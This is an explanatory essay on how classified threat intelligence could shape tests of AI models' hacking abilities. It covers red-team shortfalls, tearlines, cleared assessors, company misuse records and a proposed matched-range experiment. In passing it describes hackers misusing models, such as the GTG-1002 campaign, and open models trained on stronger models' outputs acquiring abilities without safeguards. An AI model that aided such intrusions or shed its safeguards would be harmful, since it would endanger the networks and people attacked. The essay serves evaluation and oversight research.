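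This hasn't guaranteed a realistic enemy. During the 2010s the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) repeatedly warned in annual reports that red teams weren't fully portraying advanced state attackers. Many of the obstacles DOT&E described were practical. Demand for the teams grew while private companies hired away their members. Officers running exercises seldom let an attack go as far as a capable enemy would take it, because that would disrupt the training. In its report for 2018, DOT&E warned that an incomplete portrayal of the threat could give commanders false confidence. The teams still broke into many systems, often with fairly simple techniques.

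A government that builds a classified AI test may run into the same obstacles. Its analysts may have an excellent file on a state group, but someone with a clearance still has to spend months turning the file into a working network with believable defenders.

No published results from these schemes measure what secret intelligence adds. The CBEST findings don't compare tests GCHQ reviewed with tests it didn't, and DOT&E's warnings are about how far the red teams fell short.

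The Bank of England might be able to estimate roughly how much GCHQ's secrets changed the tests. Its contract terms for the 2016 scheme let it request every draft of the threat reports, so if it kept them, it could compare the versions before and after GCHQ's review. If GCHQ usually changed only a few details, its secrets probably made little difference. If it often added an attacker or a scenario, the Bank could check whether the additions led the attack teams to weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. Regulators commented on the same drafts, though, so some of the changes may have come from them.

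### Tearlines

AI testers could use several methods to bring secret knowledge into tests that outsiders can run or check. The most established is the tearline, a less secret version of a report that leaves out how the agency got the information. The name comes from a line across a printed report. The text below the line could be safely torn off and shared.

The agency has to decide how much detail to leave in. Suppose it has intercepted messages from the state group that logs in to accountancy firms only during office hours.

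| Version | What a test builder reads |
|---|---|
| Secret report | Intercepted messages show that this group logs in to accountancy firms only from nine to five, and that no firm has ever noticed |
| Detailed tearline | Some state intruders log in to professional firms only during office hours, and security teams rarely investigate |
| Vague tearline | Security teams can miss intruders who have valid passwords |

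A test builder could use the detailed tearline to make the simulated security team less alert, but the hackers might recognise themselves in it and change their hours. Any competent builder would learn nothing new from the vague one.

The agency has to write a tearline only once, and any number of builders can then use it and compare it with other evidence. The long public advisories on Snake and Volt Typhoon did much the same job. However, readers can't properly judge a claim without knowing its source, and a tearline can make an analyst's guess look as solid as an intercepted order. The agency can help by stating how confident it is, as US agencies did about Volt Typhoon's purpose.

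Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration used a related method for a safeguard they announced in 2025. It is a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in a form the company's engineers could read. Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations and reported that it was right about 96% of the time. Such a list works well for recognising dangerous questions, but it would be less useful for building a range, which has to imitate how defenders respond over hours or days.

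### Reviewers who don't give reasons

An agency can also lend its experts to the builders of an open range. An expert might ask the builders to make the range's security team less alert without explaining why, and outsiders could still run the finished range and publish the results. GCHQ's comments on CBEST reports and the NCSC's review of Zero Energy roughly followed this pattern, though neither organisation has said how much it relied on secret knowledge.

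If an expert from a spy agency asks for a single change to the test, anyone who hears about it will guess that the agency has a reason. The test's builders could limit what her request reveals by preparing eight versions of the security team, all plausible on public evidence, and letting her choose one. Her choice can convey at most three bits of information, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. It often conveys less, because she might have chosen the same version from public evidence. However, all eight versions may be wrong.

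The builders also can't challenge her request if she won't explain it. She might be relying on an outdated file or generalising from one unusual victim. In CBEST, the attack team has to trace each step to a scenario based on evidence, and it couldn't do that for a step based on an unexplained request.

One remedy is to run the same models before and after the change and publish both results. If a model's success rate stays at 30%, it matters little whether the expert was right. If it rises to 60%, outsiders know that the alertness of security teams strongly affects the results, and they can study real teams themselves. They might confirm her advice or show that it was mistaken, without her having to reveal her source.

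### Scores without tasks

A government could instead keep a test entirely secret and publish only the scores. Outsiders couldn't run the test, but they could compare its results with those from a public range. If ten models finished in nearly the same order on both, a developer could use the public range to predict how its next model would do on the secret test. If one model did far better on the secret test than on the public range, its developer and other researchers would know to investigate.

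A single overall score reveals little about the test, but a company that submits fifty versions of a model can learn which training changes raise its score, even if it never sees a question. The testers can slow this down by limiting submissions and rounding the results.

Outsiders also need some assurance that the test hasn't changed between models. Whenever the testers revise it, they could rerun a few older models and publish those scores. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but an inspector with a clearance could later use it to confirm that every model was given the same test.

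These measures can't show that the tasks were sound. They also require a government willing to publish scores, and in June US officials reportedly told CAISI to pause even its ordinary reports.

### Cleared outside assessors

Faulty tasks are easier to find if someone other than their builders can inspect them. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as separate assessors, because it objects to the NSA's director both setting the standard for covered models and deciding which models meet it. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE centre and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

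These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess. The proposal compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine a cloud service before officials authorise it for US agencies.

Of these methods, only this one lets someone outside the NSA look at everything. An assessor could find out whether some tasks fail to register successful attacks, whether the threshold makes sense and whether the intelligence supports the design.

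But the centres are more independent of the AI companies than of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which already funds these centres and would choose the assessors. The NSA also sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor may hesitate to tell an important customer that its test is badly designed. Assessors who also reported to the congressional intelligence committees would be in a stronger position to criticise the test.

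The federation accepts that another step would take time and money. Some of the delay is avoidable, because an assessor can inspect the benchmark before there is a model to test and then spot-check results. The public would still have to trust the assessor, but the assessor could publish a short statement without revealing the tasks. If the statement reported faults in 12 of 100 tasks and said the NSA had fixed 10 of them, outsiders would know much more about the test than they do now.

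### What AI companies see

AI companies have records of hackers misusing their models, and using these records requires no clearance. The fullest example is Google DeepMind's 2025 evaluation framework, which used such records to choose and weight its challenges. Google DeepMind published the kinds of attack it had found but not the records themselves, much as a tearline in an intelligence report shares the substance without revealing the sources.

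For AI testing, these records have an advantage over most intelligence files because a company can see which jobs hackers give to a model, while a file on a state group's past intrusions describes people working without much help from AI. But the 2025 data is limited by what people thought models could do. Few hackers would have asked an early model to take over a whole network, so weights based on their requests could underestimate how much that ability matters once models have it.

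Companies have since disclosed more serious cases, such as Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign. They also exchange information privately. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026) described a channel run by the Frontier Model Forum, which he heads. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use it to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. He also called for evaluations that reflect realistic threats, including how intruders keep their access, and for studies of how much models help human hackers.

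He asked for clearer rules on what antitrust and export law allow competitors to tell one another, and on when the public could see what companies tell the government in confidence. Until the rules are clearer, company lawyers may hold back information that would help testers.

The six companies could estimate how much each misses by counting the hacking groups that more than one has seen, much as Bouwman and colleagues compared two sellers of threat intelligence. The estimate would have the same weakness, since conspicuous groups would appear in everyone's records. No company would see a group that runs an open model on its own computers. Meserole warned about open models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, because these models can gain the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If careful hackers move to such models, the companies' records will increasingly describe careless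 hackers.

AI companies' records can therefore replace some of what intelligence agencies know about AI misuse, but they are less useful for designing the defenders in a cyber range. A company can see that a hacker asked its model for help with a stolen password, but it usually can't see whether anyone at the victim's office noticed him using the password.

### Testing the same models on matched ranges

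An experiment could show whether secret knowledge changes the results of AI tests. A team without clearances would build ten simulated networks from public sources, each with a goal for the attacker. A cleared team would copy each network and change only the parts that seem unrealistic given its classified files. It would work from copies because two teams that started separately would build different networks even if they knew the same things.

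The cleared team would also fix some ordinary mistakes, as anyone reviewing a design would. So an equally skilled team with only public sources should revise another copy of the original. Any effect of secret knowledge should then appear as a difference between the two revised versions.

The testers would run eight released models on every version, with the same software and the same limits. Before seeing any results, they would set the score at which a model counts as dangerous. With twenty attempts per model on each version of each network, the experiment would need 10 × 3 × 8 × 20 = 4,800 runs. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the runs would cost about $800,000. Building the networks would probably cost more.

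The cleared team could then publish just two numbers for each comparison. One is the rank correlation, which measures how similarly two versions order the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two versions. The result is 1 if both versions rank the models in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The other number is how many models would be rated dangerous on one version but not the other.

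Invented scores show why both are necessary. Suppose a model counts as dangerous at 0.60 or above.

| Model | Public version | Classified version, case 1 | Classified version, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| G | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
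| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Decisions that differ | | 2 | 0 |

In case 1, the classified version is harder for every model by the same amount. The order doesn't change, but C and D are no longer rated dangerous. A developer could still use the public version to predict which of its models would score highest, though it would need a lower threshold. In case 2, each model swaps places with a neighbour, so every d is 1 and ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. A government that only wants to know which models are dangerous would get the same answer from both versions.

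Some differences would arise by chance, so the testers should also run the public version twice and compare the results. If the classified and public versions agree about as well as the two public runs do, secret knowledge has made no detectable difference. The testers should also include more than eight models if they can, because with only eight, a measured correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

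Foreign hackers would learn very little from the two numbers. With eight models, the count of differing decisions can only range from zero to eight, and no value shows which alarm or login system the cleared team changed. The government could tell developers privately whether their own models were affected.

A large difference between the two versions' results would show that secret knowledge affects the outcome, but the classified version could still be less accurate. The NSA could find out by checking which version better predicts what the same models achieve against real networks, where it has reportedly been trying Mythos.

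The agency might also be tempted to withhold an embarrassing result, particularly one showing that its secrets made no difference. It should promise before the experiment begins to publish both numbers, whatever they are, and let a research centre it doesn't fund check the calculation.
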